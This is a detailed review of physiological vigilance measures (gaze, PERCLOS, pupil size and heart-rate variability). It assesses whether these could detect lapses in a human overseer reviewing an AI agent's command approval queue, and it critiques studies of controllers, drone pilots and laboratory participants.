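A slow tracker can record where the eyes went but not how fast they moved. An eye moving at 30 degrees per second covers 0.06 degrees between readings if the tracker takes 500 readings a second, and half a degree if it takes 60. At the slower rate, that movement is hard to tell from the tracker's own jitter, and a short saccade during reading is over in about two readings. Prendez (2026) reviews 23 studies of vigilance sensors in the dissertation *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, puts the average eye tracker at a few thousand dollars, and notes that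 people typically find head-mounted ones comfortable only for shorter periods. A desk-mounted tracker is therefore the better choice for an overseer who sits at one screen for three hours. The software must also log what the screen displayed at each moment, because once the text has scrolled, the gaze point alone doesn't show what the overseer was looking at.

### Where the person looks

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so an overseer whose eyes never came near a line has almost certainly not read it. As vigilance falls, people would presumably look at fewer of the places that matter, reach new items later and follow a more repetitive path. This fits the studies in Prendez's review, where lower vigilance went with slower first fixations on new targets and lower gaze entropy, a measure of how widely fixations are spread over a display. Each finding comes from a single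 study, however.

Gartenberg and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They asked students to play air traffic controllers for 40 minutes and analysed data from 57 of them, 54 of whom had usable eye data. Every two seconds, two small letters appeared far apart for about half a second. Certain combinations of letter and colour meant a collision, and the student then had to press a key. Collisions occurred in 40 of the 1,200 trials.

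As the session went on, students caught fewer collisions and looked at both letters less often. Over the whole session, they looked at both in 82% to 87% of trials, depending on the version of the task. They also took longer to reach the first letter, to move to the second and, above all, to respond after that. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute this to "microlapses", interruptions of thought that last tens of milliseconds and add up within a trial until the letters have disappeared.

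The analysis compared ten-minute blocks, so it shows that coverage and detection fell together but does not show that skipping a particular letter caused a particular miss. It also left out the 11% of trials in which the tracker recorded no fixation, which may include some of the worst lapses. Skipped letters do not fully explain the fall in detection, because the students also became less willing to report a collision. False alarms fell too, and a measure of response bias roughly doubled.

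The half-second display limits how far this applies to an approval queue, where a shell command stays on the screen until someone answers. A queue can still measure coverage, meaning whether the overseer looked at the parts of the command that matter to the decision before clicking. A designer has to specify those parts in advance, such as the path that a delete command will act on. Layout can make the measure misleading, because people's eyes land on anything in the middle of the screen whether or not they want to read it. Expertise can too, because an experienced overseer may rightly skip most of a familiar command.

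### How the eyes move

The brainstem circuits that drive saccades depend on arousal, the body's general level of activation. When arousal drops, saccades should become slower and, in a search task, shorter. Fixations might lengthen as the person takes longer to process each spot.

Bodala and colleagues tested this with twelve students, who watched a simulated factory for 45 minutes and pressed a key whenever an intruder in military uniform appeared, which happened every 60 to 90 seconds. During the first 15 minutes, saccades became smaller and slower and blinks more frequent. Then bursts of simulated rain made the search harder, and each time it rained, all three trends reversed. Reaction times averaged 4.6 seconds in the first 15 minutes and 3.65 seconds in the phase with rain.

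This fits the underload theory. But the rain also changed what the students saw, and people may move their eyes differently when they search through rain. Each student saw only 10 to 15 intruders in the first phase, and their reaction times varied widely. The result links eye movements to slower responses, which is weaker evidence than a link to missed intruders. Saccade size and speed also aren't independent evidence, because larger saccades are faster.

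Other studies found changes in opposite directions. In Prendez's review, two found slower saccades at low vigilance, one found faster ones, and a fourth found that the direction depended on how mentally fatigued people were. Prendez also cites one source in which fixations grew longer as alertness fell and another in which they grew shorter.

Reading is the most serious confound when measuring the gaze of someone who oversees an AI system. People make short saccades along a line when they read, and long ones when they skim a page or search a picture. An alarm set for short, slow saccades could go off when an overseer stops skimming and starts reading a suspicious command word by word. At a minimum, a designer would have to compare saccades made during reading with others made while reading similar text in a similar layout.

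### Blinks and PERCLOS

Sleepy people blink for longer, and their eyelids droop between blinks. PERCLOS, the most thoroughly tested eye-based measure of drowsiness, is the percentage of time that the eyes are more than 80% closed. If an overseer's eyes are that far closed for a total of nine seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15%. Abe (2023) notes in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* that PERCLOS rises as performance worsens, even on tasks where people respond to sounds. Blocked vision therefore can't fully explain the link. Drooping lids also accompany a change in the brain, in which networks that normally work in opposition become less distinct.

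In the best-known validation of PERCLOS, by Dinges and colleagues in 1998, ten adults stayed awake for 42 hours and repeatedly took the psychomotor vigilance task, the reaction-time test for sleep loss. PERCLOS tracked their lapses more closely than several other measures did, including brain waves and blinks. It also ranked first in later work with 24 adults who stayed awake for 40 hours, although a measure of heart-rate variability did about as well at two of the three levels of impairment tested.

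Outside such tests the record is mixed, and Abe lists many exceptions:

- In a driving simulator, PERCLOS did not change when people lost two to four hours of sleep.
- On a closed track, it rose in young drivers after 29 hours awake but not in drivers aged 50 to 65, although the older drivers strayed more in their lane.
- Ten adults who stayed awake for up to 28 hours showed no rise while they flew a simulated drone. They showed none on the reaction-time test either, so the fault may lie with the equipment.

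The PERCLOS reading depends on the equipment. When 22 people went without sleep for a night, one device, which took three readings a second, showed no change in PERCLOS, while another showed a rise in a nearly identical measure. Researchers also disagree about when an eye counts as closed (less than 20%, 25% or 30% open) and whether to leave out quick blinks, so a threshold from one product may not suit another. Glasses, reflections and head movements can hide the eyelids, and short measurement periods reduce accuracy. But PERCLOS doesn't need a precise gaze point. Researchers have measured it in air traffic controllers with a laptop's front-facing camera, and found higher values on evening and night shifts in one of two control units.

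Blink rate is easier to measure but harder to interpret. In Prendez's review, all five studies that reported blink rate found that it rose as vigilance fell. But people also blink less when something interests them or when they read closely, and more when the air is dry or their contact lenses irritate them. An overseer who finishes reading code and waits for the next request could blink more without being less alert.

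The larger problem is that the validation studies kept people awake for a day or more and counted slow reactions to an obvious signal. This tests arousal vigilance, but an overseer mostly needs executive vigilance. PERCLOS is therefore a reasonable alarm for an overseer who is nodding off, but Abe warns that it may not be sensitive enough to detect inattention or distraction in people who aren't falling asleep.

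### Pupil size

Pupils respond mainly to light. When the light is constant, their size also follows activity in the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that releases noradrenaline and helps regulate alertness. Researchers measure the resting size just before an event and the brief widening after it. A drowsy person should have smaller resting pupils, and a disengaged person should show less widening when something relevant appears.

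*Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (Martin, Whittaker and Johnston, 2022) measured resting pupil size and the widening around each key press in 28 students. For 30 minutes, the students watched four striped patches turn in steps, like clock hands. Six times a minute, one patch briefly fell out of step with the others. The students detected 69% of these events in the first ten minutes and 60% in the last ten, and their responses slowed. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but their criterion became stricter, meaning that they needed stronger evidence before pressing the key. Resting pupil size before the events stayed about the same across the three ten-minute periods, but the pupils widened less around each key press as the session went on.

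That signal would be unavailable when a person misses an event, because the reliable decline was in the widening around key presses and there would be no key press. The response to missed events also appeared to shrink, but not reliably. Across about 4,100 responses, neither resting size nor widening correlated significantly with how quickly the person reacted. The widening is also tiny. Around a correct response it peaked at an average of 5.6%, or about 0.2 millimetres for a pupil 4 millimetres wide, which is the resolution given in the tracker's manual. Martin and colleagues could detect the change only by averaging many events.

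More encouragingly, in the first 20 minutes pupils widened more after missed events than after ordinary steps, as if people had registered the event without deciding to respond. Martin and colleagues caution that key presses just outside the permitted time may explain part of this. If the effect is real, a system might one day ask overseers to look again at items their pupils reacted to. However, the widening peaked 1.3 seconds after the event, and an overseer who approves items quickly may have clicked by then.

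van den Brink, Murphy and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Pupil Diameter Tracks Lapses of Attention*, looked at resting size more closely. Their 28 participants saw a stream of city scenes, one every 0.8 seconds, and pressed a key for each. They had to hold back for the 10% of images that showed mountains, much as the students in the online digit task had to hold back for a 3. Over blocks of about eight minutes, pupils became smaller while errors became more common and responses slower, so small pupils seemed to go with lapses.

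But this relationship disappeared when van den Brink and colleagues took account of how long each block had been running, because pupil size and performance had both changed with time. An alarm for small pupils would mostly have tracked the time elapsed. A U-shaped pattern remained, in which people did worst when their pupils were unusually small or unusually large. Errors were also more common when the pupil was stable or widening than when it was shrinking, even after the correction for time. The effects were modest. A change of one standard deviation in a pupil measure went with a change of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in performance.

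This history is a reason to read summaries of the field carefully. Prendez's text lists the study by van den Brink and colleagues among those that found larger pupils at low vigilance, but the accompanying table gives it the opposite sign, and neither the text nor the table describes the U-shape.

The conditions in both experiments were also very different from those in an office. Participants rested their heads on a support and kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, and the experimenters matched the brightness of the images. Van den Brink and colleagues excluded people who wore glasses. When an overseer switches from a dark terminal window to a white web page, the change in light alters the size of the pupil far more than any lapse would. Looking towards the edge of the screen also changes how large the pupil appears to the camera. A designer could correct for some of this by logging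 screen brightness and gaze position, but the correction would have to be accurate to a small fraction of a millimetre.

### Missed warnings in traffic control

The studies so far mostly compare averages over minutes, but *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) examined individual misses. Twenty-six postgraduate students, none of them working controllers, watched a 50-minute recording of air traffic and counted aircraft as they entered, took off and landed. They also had to record the type of each of 189 warnings, which appeared one at a time, for ten seconds each, in a separate part of the screen. A desk-mounted eye tracker took 60 readings a second.

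Participants missed or misrecorded about 11% of the roughly 4,900 warnings shown. They never looked at 328, looked at another 109 but recorded nothing, and recorded 95 as the wrong type. Li and colleagues chose the 50-minute length to avoid mental fatigue, and warnings came almost four times a minute, so participants probably made most of these mistakes because they were busy rather than tired.

The researchers then trained computer models on data about fixations, saccades, blinks and pupils to sort warnings into four types: never looked at, looked at but not recorded, recorded wrongly, and recorded correctly. The best models using eye data alone were right 74% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Adding information on whether a warning came straight after another raised accuracy to 79%.

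These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice. The models received the number of fixations on the warning area, and Li and colleagues had defined the first type as having none, so that quarter of the data was very easy to classify. If the models sorted all of it correctly, the 74% implies about 65% on the other three types. The recordings also differed in length, because they lasted the full ten seconds if a participant recorded nothing and otherwise ended at the response. Finally, the researchers used roughly equal numbers of each type, although participants handled almost nine in ten warnings correctly. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of those correctly handled warnings, it would raise about 220 false alarms, compared with 109 real cases of looking without recording.

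Most importantly for a warning system, the models used gaze recorded while the warning was on the screen, so they recognised a failure as it happened or just afterwards and did not predict it. That could still be useful in an approval queue, where the software can hold a request for a second look. Predicting a failure requires earlier data. *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics* (Li, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the 2025 study's first author, predicts the outcome from shifts between different kinds of fixation before an alert appears. Its accuracy is 78%, compared with 71% to 73% for older sets of measures. Accuracy alone is not very informative when one outcome is much more common than the others, and Li notes that this imbalance has reduced the share of failures that existing methods catch.

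In 2024, Li and four colleagues published a benchmark for using eye tracking to predict vigilance in vessel traffic controllers, who guide ships from shore. *Proactive mental fatigue detection of traffic control operators using bagged trees* addresses the problem that standard statistics on fixations, saccades and blinks need long recordings and depend heavily on the tracker. It summarises the gaze data as histograms instead, which improved a fatigue detector in a case study at a vessel traffic centre. Both projects aim to detect a state, vigilance or fatigue, so a good score in either would not show how many missed ships it could prevent.

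### Looking at an error without judging it

Participants looked at 109 warnings but did not record them, which is the closest laboratory match to the case of the overseer whose eyes pass over the folder's name. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between these warnings and correctly recorded ones in the number of fixations or the total time spent looking.

Two other measures differed, but neither reveals much about judgment. Participants made smaller saccades when they recorded nothing, perhaps only because they didn't look across the screen to the recording buttons. Their first look at these warnings also came later, so some may have noticed the warning and run out of time. Pupil size differed between the two groups in the right eye but not the left, which is odd for a sign of mental effort, because the two pupils normally change together.

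Gaze data can also wrongly suggest that a person missed something. Li's thesis points out that people sometimes detect an alert from the corner of the eye without ever fixating it. This is more plausible for a flashing aircraft label than for a wrong word in a command, which nobody can read from the edge of their vision. If the tracker is accurate to the line, a missing fixation on text is therefore good evidence that the person didn't read it.

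A fixation on the right line is much weaker evidence that the person judged it. Comprehension is hard to observe directly, and Li and colleagues had to infer awareness from what participants recorded rather than from where they looked.

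## Measuring heart-rate variability

Heart-rate variability (HRV) can help only indirectly, as a rough sign of how hard the overseer is working or how drowsy they have become, because it doesn't record where they looked, as eye tracking does. Many other things also change HRV, some far more than attention does.

### Why the beat varies

The heart's natural pacemaker is a small patch of cells in its upper right chamber. Without nerve signals, it would set off about 100 beats a minute in a young adult. Sympathetic nerves, which ready the body for exertion or danger, speed up this rate, while the vagus nerve, the main nerve of the parasympathetic system, slows it down. The vagus has the stronger influence at rest, so most people sitting quietly have a pulse well below 100.

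A vagal signal affects the heart within about one beat and wears off in a second or two, while a sympathetic signal takes several seconds to build up and longer to fade. Differences between one beat and the next therefore come almost entirely from the vagus. Most of them follow breathing, because the vagus slows the heart less as a person breathes in and more as they breathe out. Slower waves in heart rate, lasting about ten seconds, come largely from the reflex that steadies blood pressure, and both sets of nerves contribute to them.

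Psychologists took an interest in HRV because the brain regions that control the vagus overlap with the prefrontal regions used to stay on task. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting theory that strong vagal influence at rest goes with good control over thought and emotion, but they caution that a single nerve pathway is unlikely to explain the link. In *Enhanced cardiac vagal tone in mental fatigue*, Matuz, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) note that the vagus has less influence on the heart when the locus coeruleus, a brainstem centre that also affects pupil size, is more active. HRV should therefore rise as drowsiness shrinks the pupils.

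### From heartbeats to SDNN and RMSSD

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the chest. Each beat produces a tall spike, and software lists the times between spikes in milliseconds. Two formulas then summarise the list:

SDNN = √[sum of (interval − mean interval)² ÷ (number of intervals − 1)]

RMSSD = √[mean of (interval − previous interval)²]

For example, intervals of 800, 810, 790, 830 and 770 ms have a mean of 800 ms, or 75 beats a minute. They differ from the mean by 0, 10, −10, 30 and −30 ms, and the squares of these differences add up to 2,000. Dividing by four gives 500, and the square root of that, 22.4 ms, is the SDNN. RMSSD uses the differences between successive intervals, which are 10, −20, 40 and −60 ms. Their squares add up to 5,700, so the mean square is 1,425, and its square root, 37.7 ms, is the RMSSD.

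Sorting the same five intervals from shortest to longest leaves SDNN at 22.4 ms but cuts RMSSD to 15.8 ms, because the differences between successive intervals become smaller. RMSSD responds to rapid changes, so it mostly reflects the activity of the vagus nerve. SDNN also includes slow drifts from any source, unless the software removes them first. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of RMSSD because a few people have very high values.

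### How long to record

At 75 beats per minute, five beats last four seconds, roughly one breath. A standard deviation calculated from five intervals would typically be off by about a third, even if the intervals were independent. Using a full minute of beats would reduce the error to about 8%, but neighbouring intervals resemble each other, so the real error is larger. A minute also holds only two full cycles of the slowest waves included in standard analyses of short recordings, which take 25 seconds each. A sigh or a shift in the chair can noticeably alter the result.

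The usual guideline is to record for five minutes, but *Comparing two relaxation procedures to ease fatigue in multiple sclerosis* (Garis, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) cites work that found 10 to 60 seconds adequate for RMSSD. That may be enough to compare the averages of two groups sitting still in a laboratory. A warning, however, depends on a single reading from one person, so averaging can't reduce the error. SDNN values from recordings of different lengths also aren't comparable, because longer recordings capture slower fluctuations in heart rate.

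Longer windows cover several decisions at once. An overseer who handles 300 requests in three hours makes about eight decisions every five minutes, so HRV measured over five minutes can describe that stretch of work but not the moment before a particular click.

### Breathing, posture, coffee and fitness

Slow, deep breathing makes the heart speed up and slow down more with each breath. When Garis and colleagues asked people with multiple sclerosis to breathe about five times a minute, the participants' SDNN rose, but their RMSSD did not change reliably. An overseer who sighs with boredom or takes a few calming breaths may therefore produce a higher reading. Speech breaks up the rhythm of breathing and often raises the heart rate, so a warning system should discard data recorded while the overseer was talking.

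Standing up reduces vagal influence on the heart within seconds, so changes in posture can distort even a comparison between rest and work. Luque-Casado, Zabala and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Performance and Heart Rate Variability*, recorded resting HRV with participants lying down and working HRV with them sitting up, so posture accounts for some of the difference. Matuz and colleagues took both readings from seated people, with knees at a right angle and feet flat on the floor. They also asked participants to avoid caffeine, alcohol and hard exercise beforehand, which no employer can expect of someone on a three-hour watch. The effect of caffeine varies with dose and habit, so there is no standard correction for it.

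Physical fitness makes a large difference to heart-rate variability. Luque-Casado and colleagues compared 13 fit young men, mostly competitive cyclists, with 13 unfit young men. At rest, average RMSSD was 92 ms in the fit group and 62 ms in the unfit group. A system that treated an RMSSD of 60 ms as the sign of a relaxed person would be measuring fitness instead.

### Missed beats and optical sensors

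If the software overlooks one beat, two intervals merge into one of double length. Suppose that the RMSSD of 37.7 ms in the example held for a full five minutes, and the software missed one beat out of 375. RMSSD would come out near 70 ms. Premature beats, which start outside the natural pacemaker and are common in healthy people, distort it in a similar way. (The "NN" in SDNN stands for "normal to normal", meaning that such beats don't count.)

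Researchers clean the list of intervals between heartbeats before calculating variability. Luque-Casado and colleagues deleted intervals that differed by more than 25% from their neighbours and filled the gaps with interpolated values. McGarry and colleagues checked the heartbeat spikes by eye, then used a program that restores missed beats and removes extra ones, and confirmed that it had corrected less than 15 seconds of any five-minute segment. Heavier correction can smooth away real variation.

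Wristbands and finger clips shine light into the skin and detect the pulse of blood that follows each heartbeat. This pulse has a rounded peak, which is harder to time than the spike in the heart's voltage, and the delay before it arrives varies with blood pressure and breathing. The resulting errors inflate RMSSD, especially when the true value is low. If the timing of each pulse is off by a random error of about 10 ms, a true RMSSD of 40 ms is measured as 47 ms and a true 20 ms as 32 ms, so a drop by half would look like a drop by a third.

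Movement is a bigger problem, especially at the wrist of someone who types. Many consumer wristbands and rings measure HRV mainly during sleep, when the hand is still. Garis and colleagues chose a finger sensor because it was quicker to fit and less intrusive than an ECG. They put it on the hand that participants used less, but an overseer needs both hands. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, clipped their sensor to the ear lobe, which is a better place for desk work. A chest strap that records the heart's voltage would be better still.

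### Which way HRV moves

Even with good equipment and carefully cleaned data, the hardest problem is deciding whether a rise or a fall in HRV is cause for concern. The usual rule is that mental load lowers HRV. *Heart rate variability as a dual-use digital biomarker* gives an example from simulated flight, in which RMSSD fell as pilots worked harder during take-off, navigation and landing.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of load in 102 students, who sat in a simulator while the car drove itself. For about 90 seconds at a time, they played a memory game on a tablet, comparing each picture with the previous one or, in the harder version, the one two back. SDNN was lower in the harder version, but the effect was very small (partial eta squared of 0.01). It was 0.16 for two gaze measures, how widely drivers looked from side to side and how long they watched the road. The comparison favors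 gaze a little, because a harder tablet game naturally keeps the eyes on the tablet and 90 seconds is a short window for measuring HRV. But an HRV effect this small, found across 683 simulated takeover episodes, is of little use for judging one person at one moment.

If load lowers HRV, tiredness or boredom might raise it as people stop trying. *Effects of constant and incremental modes of music volume and odor concentration* relies on this idea, treating a rise in high-frequency HRV (the part that follows breathing) as a sign of declining alertness. Among experiments that followed people through a task, some found that HRV rose, some that it fell, and some that it didn't change.

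| | Task | People | RMSSD over time | Performance over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matuz and colleagues (2021) | a memory game, about 90 minutes | 20 students | rose | accuracy and speed held up, but response times grew more erratic |
| Luque-Casado and colleagues | three reaction and timing tasks, 10 minutes of each | 26 young men | fell from 60 to 47 ms in the unfit group, no change in the fit group | not reported |
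| Garis and colleagues | listening for a repeated tone, 30 minutes | 34 people with multiple sclerosis | no significant change | reactions slowed by about 70 ms |

In the memory game used by Matuz and colleagues, students played nightclub doorkeepers who had to spot any guest with the same door or password as the guest two places earlier. Starting the game lowered their RMSSD relative to that of students who watched documentaries, as the load rule predicts. Over the next hour and a half the players' RMSSD rose steadily, and those with larger rises tended to report more fatigue (a correlation of 0.51). Yet the players' combined score for sensitivity and speed improved over the first three of five blocks and then stayed level. An alarm set for rising RMSSD would therefore have gone off even though performance had not declined. Matuz, Van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Modal Conflict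 Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task*, had found a similar rise in 23 students who judged the length of flashes and tones. That rise was also unrelated to changes in performance.

Garis and colleagues state in the abstract of their trial that the listening task significantly reduced HRV, but their results show no significant change in SDNN or RMSSD from the first half of the task to the second. The participants clearly tired, since their average fatigue rating rose from 32 to 57.

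Duration could explain part of the conflict, though one longer experiment contradicts this explanation. Luque-Casado and colleagues analysed only the first ten minutes of each task, when people may still be settling down to work. HRV might fall as people engage and rise later as they tire or ease off, with the 30-minute listening task somewhere in between. However, *Heart Rate Variability and Cognitive Function Following a Multi-Vitamin and Mineral Supplementation* reports that after at least 90 minutes, RMSSD ended 16% to 19% lower in all three conditions, and reactions slowed as well.

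The students' HRV may also have risen partly because the doorkeeper game became easier with practice. The game is difficult at first, and their scores improved as they played. A simple reaction test leaves much less to learn. Sitting still for 90 minutes probably contributed too, because some HRV measures also rose in the students who watched documentaries, though by less.

The participants also differed. In the study by Luque-Casado and colleagues, whether RMSSD fell depended on fitness, and multiple sclerosis can damage the nerves that control the heart, which might hide a change that healthy people would show. Penfold, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *Decreased Heart Rate Variability Is Associated with Increased Fatigue* that lower HRV generally goes with more fatigue in medical populations. The multiple sclerosis patients fit this pattern, as those with more lasting fatigue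 had lower RMSSD late in the task (a correlation of −0.46). In the students, however, a larger rise in RMSSD went with more fatigue. The two findings are compatible because the first compares RMSSD levels between patients, while the second compares how much each student's RMSSD changed. But a designer who sets an alarm for falling HRV because of the medical finding may be choosing the wrong direction.

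Pooled results don't show clearly how mental fatigue affects heart-rate variability. In *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, Goodman, Collins and colleagues (2025) combined experiments that compared a mentally tiring task with something easier, usually a video. SDNN was lower with the tiring task (a standardised difference of −0.33, from five data sets), but RMSSD was higher (0.25, from 13). High-frequency power, which should move with RMSSD, did not differ. The difference in RMSSD was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only tasks of 30 minutes or more. Comparing a task with a video also can't separate the effects of effort and fatigue, because people doing the task are working harder as well as growing more tired.

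Most of these results fit the idea that HRV partly follows effort. Matuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which tired people performed better and their HRV fell once they were offered a reward. If HRV does partly follow effort, a rise may indicate that someone has stopped trying hard, but it can't show whether the work still required hard effort.

### Differences between people in one vigilance task

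McGarry and colleagues came closest to testing what a warning system would need, because they followed each person's HRV through a classic vigilance task. Thirty-two volunteers from a Texas university, 28 of them women, watched pictures of a pressure gauge, each shown for a fifth of a second. The needle normally pointed to twelve o'clock, but in 10% of the pictures it pointed 2.5 degrees further clockwise, and participants had to press the spacebar when they saw this. Some saw 15 pictures a minute and others 50. They rested for five minutes, worked for 30, took a break of nearly six minutes and worked for ten more, wearing an ECG throughout.

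On average, performance declined as expected. Over the first 30 minutes, sensitivity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.94 to 0.91 at the slow pace and from 0.86 to 0.84 at the fast pace. But between a third and two thirds of the participants improved, depending on the measure. This fits a suggestion reported in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the decline is easier to see in groups than in individuals.

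The researchers dropped one person whose RMSSD was implausibly low and flat. They analysed the other 31 with growth curve modelling, which fits a path over time to each person as well as to the group. On a logarithmic scale, 83% of the variance in RMSSD came from differences between people. From the model, they estimated that 95% of people have a resting RMSSD between 11 and 65 ms. An alarm with one threshold for everyone would therefore mostly pick out the same people every day, whatever their state.

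Changes within a person accounted for only 17% of the variance, and they had no common direction. The average slope did not differ significantly from zero in any part of the session. From rest to the first five minutes of work, the model's 95% range ran from a fall of 39% to a rise of 84%. A single, nearly flat line fit everyone adequately for the first 20 minutes of the task. In the last ten minutes people diverged again, with some readings rising and others falling. Each person's readings also varied by about 10% around their fitted path, so a change of less than about 20% between consecutive five-minute windows could easily be noise.

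McGarry and colleagues also asked whether RMSSD followed a different path in people whose sensitivity fell a lot than in people whose sensitivity fell little. Adding the size of the decrement to the model raised the share of the variance in RMSSD that it explained from 3.9% to 8.1%. People with a decrement one standard deviation larger than average had a resting RMSSD about 19% higher, and their RMSSD dropped more when they started work and again when they stopped for the break. The higher resting value is the opposite of what the theory about self-control predicts.

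The size of the decrement was not related to how RMSSD changed during the 30 minutes of work, which is when a warning would have to operate. Neither the slowing of responses nor the pace of the task was related to HRV. The researchers suggest screening people before a watch, or moving someone to other work if their HRV drops sharply at the start, but that is premature with 31 people. The analysis was also exploratory, and only one of its five predictors reached significance (p = 0.033). If there were no real effects, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time.

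### Why a bored overseer can look calm

A rise in RMSSD alone doesn't show that an overseer is about to miss an error. Two overseers, each an hour into a watch, could both have an RMSSD that has risen from 35 to 45 ms. One has learned how the agent works, checks the path in every delete command and finds the job easy. The other approves commands while thinking about dinner. Both are sitting still, breathing slowly and making little effort, so the vagus slows both hearts in much the same way. The rise is real in both cases, but only the second overseer is about to miss a command that deletes the customer's folder.

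A falling RMSSD is just as ambiguous, since it can accompany struggle, careful checking or an unpleasant message from a manager. An alarm for falling HRV would also miss mind-wandering, which may be the more common failure when there is little to do. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* notes that researchers generally attribute the decline in monotonous monitoring to underload or depleted resources rather than overload.

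Comparing each overseer with a personal baseline removes the differences in fitness and age that account for most of the variance. It doesn't help here, because both overseers' heart-rate variability has changed from baseline by the same amount and in the same direction.

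## Evidence from drone pilots, train drivers and other operators

Heart-rate variability alone can't distinguish a comfortable overseer from a bored one, but combining it with gaze might. Several teams have recorded both in people who fly drones, drive trains or supervise an autopilot. These tasks are closer to real work than watching a pressure gauge flash on a screen. But most of the experiments measured how hard people worked while controlling something, and few counted what people missed.

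### Eight drone pilots

In *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots*, Duval, Paas and colleagues (2022) describe a system they built to help flight schools train drone pilots. When someone works at a desk, a researcher can track their gaze by marking fixed areas of the screen and counting how often the eyes land in each. This is harder outdoors, where drone pilots usually work, because they turn their heads and everything worth looking at moves.

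Duval and colleagues used software to find the objects. The pilot wears glasses that track the eyes and film the scene. A program trained on 684 images draws a box around each object it recognises: the drone, a robot arm, the arm's wheeled base and the hand controller. If the gaze point falls inside a box, the pilot is looking at that object. A chest strap records the heartbeat. The team combined the eye and heart signals because different things distort them. Bright light, for example, narrows the pupil but doesn't affect heart-rate variability.

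The object-detection program found at least two of the three relevant objects in almost every frame from the test flights. Speed would be a problem in live use, because the fastest version handled eight frames a second on the team's computer and the newest handled only one.

The team designed the tool for the field but tested it indoors, in a long room with a three-metre ceiling. Eight people took part, four with at least 15 hours of flying experience ("experts") and four with less. They stood on a mark and flew a small drone through five one-minute tasks. They first flew freely, then circled a stationary robot arm as many times as they could. In the three test tasks, the arm moved back and forth, from side to side, or in a slalom. The table shows the group averages for these tasks and gives SDNN (the spread of the times between heartbeats) as a ranking.

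| | Back and forth | Side to side | Slalom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles flown, novices | 10.75 | 12.75 | 8.25 |
| Circles flown, experts | 12.25 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Pupil widening, novices | 0.3 mm | 0.1 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Pupil widening, experts | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Gaze changes, novices | 243 | 273 | 222 |
| Gaze changes, experts | 309 | 339 | 357 |
| SDNN, novices | lowest | highest | in between |
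| SDNN, experts | highest | lower | lower |

Across all eight pilots, the slalom produced the fewest circles and the widest pupils, and SDNN was slightly lower than in the back-and-forth task. These results are consistent with the slalom being the hardest task. But everyone flew it last, when they had the most practice and had probably got over any nerves, so difficulty was not the only influence on the bodily readings.

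The order of the other two tasks is a bigger problem. The researchers varied it between participants without regard to experience, and by chance most novices flew the back-and-forth task first, while most experts flew it second. Each group flew the most circles, and had the highest SDNN, in whichever of the two tasks most of its members flew second. Duval and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity. They say pupil size fits this explanation too, but it fits only for the novices. The experts' pupils were slightly narrower in the side-to-side task, which most of them flew before the back-and-forth task.

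The experts' pupils also widened more than the novices' in every task, even though the experts flew better in two of the three. If pupil size measured load in the same way for everyone, the experts would have been under more load. They may have been more engaged, or they may have looked at darker parts of the room. To measure the effect of brightness, the team had each participant look at four objects for ten seconds each before flying, but pilots also look at the walls and floor.

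The groups differed most clearly in gaze. Experts shifted their gaze more often, and a heat map of one expert's gaze was more concentrated than a novice's. The counts equal roughly four to six shifts a second. People usually make about three fixations a second, so the counts probably include small eye movements or jitter from the tracker.

The team reported no statistical tests for any of these differences, and with four people in each group, a single unusual pilot could produce most of them. Duval and colleagues presented a version of the study at a robotics conference in August 2023, again without tests. They described the first two flights as training and a baseline, and said they expected steadier gaze and lower HRV as difficulty increased. Contrary to that expectation, the experts' gaze shifted most in the slalom, and the novices' SDNN was lowest in the back-and-forth task rather than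 the slalom.

The study therefore offers weak evidence that pupils widen under load during active control, and good evidence that software can identify which moving object a pilot is looking at. It offers no evidence about decline in vigilance during a long watch, because each pilot flew for only about five minutes in total and steered throughout, with no rare signal to wait for. Three participants crashed, and the researchers restarted the task each time. These crashes were the closest thing to errors in the experiment, but the paper doesn't describe the pilots' eye or heart activity beforehand.

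### Workload in other drone studies

*Physiological Indicators of Workload in a Remotely Piloted Aircraft Simulation* (Hoepf, Middendorf and colleagues, 2015) tested workload more thoroughly at a US Air Force laboratory, though with only six people, all students or recent graduates. Each completed 32 trials of about seven minutes over four days. They kept a simulated drone's camera on a man fleeing by motorcycle and answered spoken questions, such as how long a flight of 240 nautical miles would take. In half the trials, they also had to follow a second man with a second drone.

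Adding a second target cut the average score from 874 to 688 out of 1,000 and raised rated workload from 32 to 55 out of 100. Heart-rate variability fell by 7%, blinks shortened from 110 to 101 milliseconds, and pupils widened by 0.25 mm. Heart rate didn't change significantly.

The team had also expected haze to make tracking harder, but it affected neither scores nor rated workload. HRV and blinks didn't change either, which counts in their favor as measures of workload. Pupils, however, were 0.19 mm narrower in the haze, a change about three quarters as large as the one from doubling the number of targets. When the researchers measured the screen, they found that the hazy scenes were almost twice as bright. This supports the reason Duval and colleagues gave for combining pupils with HRV.

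The 7% fall in HRV is an average over many trials. In the gauge-watching experiment by McGarry and colleagues, each person's five-minute readings varied by about 10% around their own trend, so a fall that small could easily go unnoticed in a single reading. This comparison is rough because the two teams calculated HRV differently. Hoepf and colleagues compared easy trials with hard ones, but didn't test whether a participant's HRV dropped shortly before a target slipped out of view, as a warning would require.

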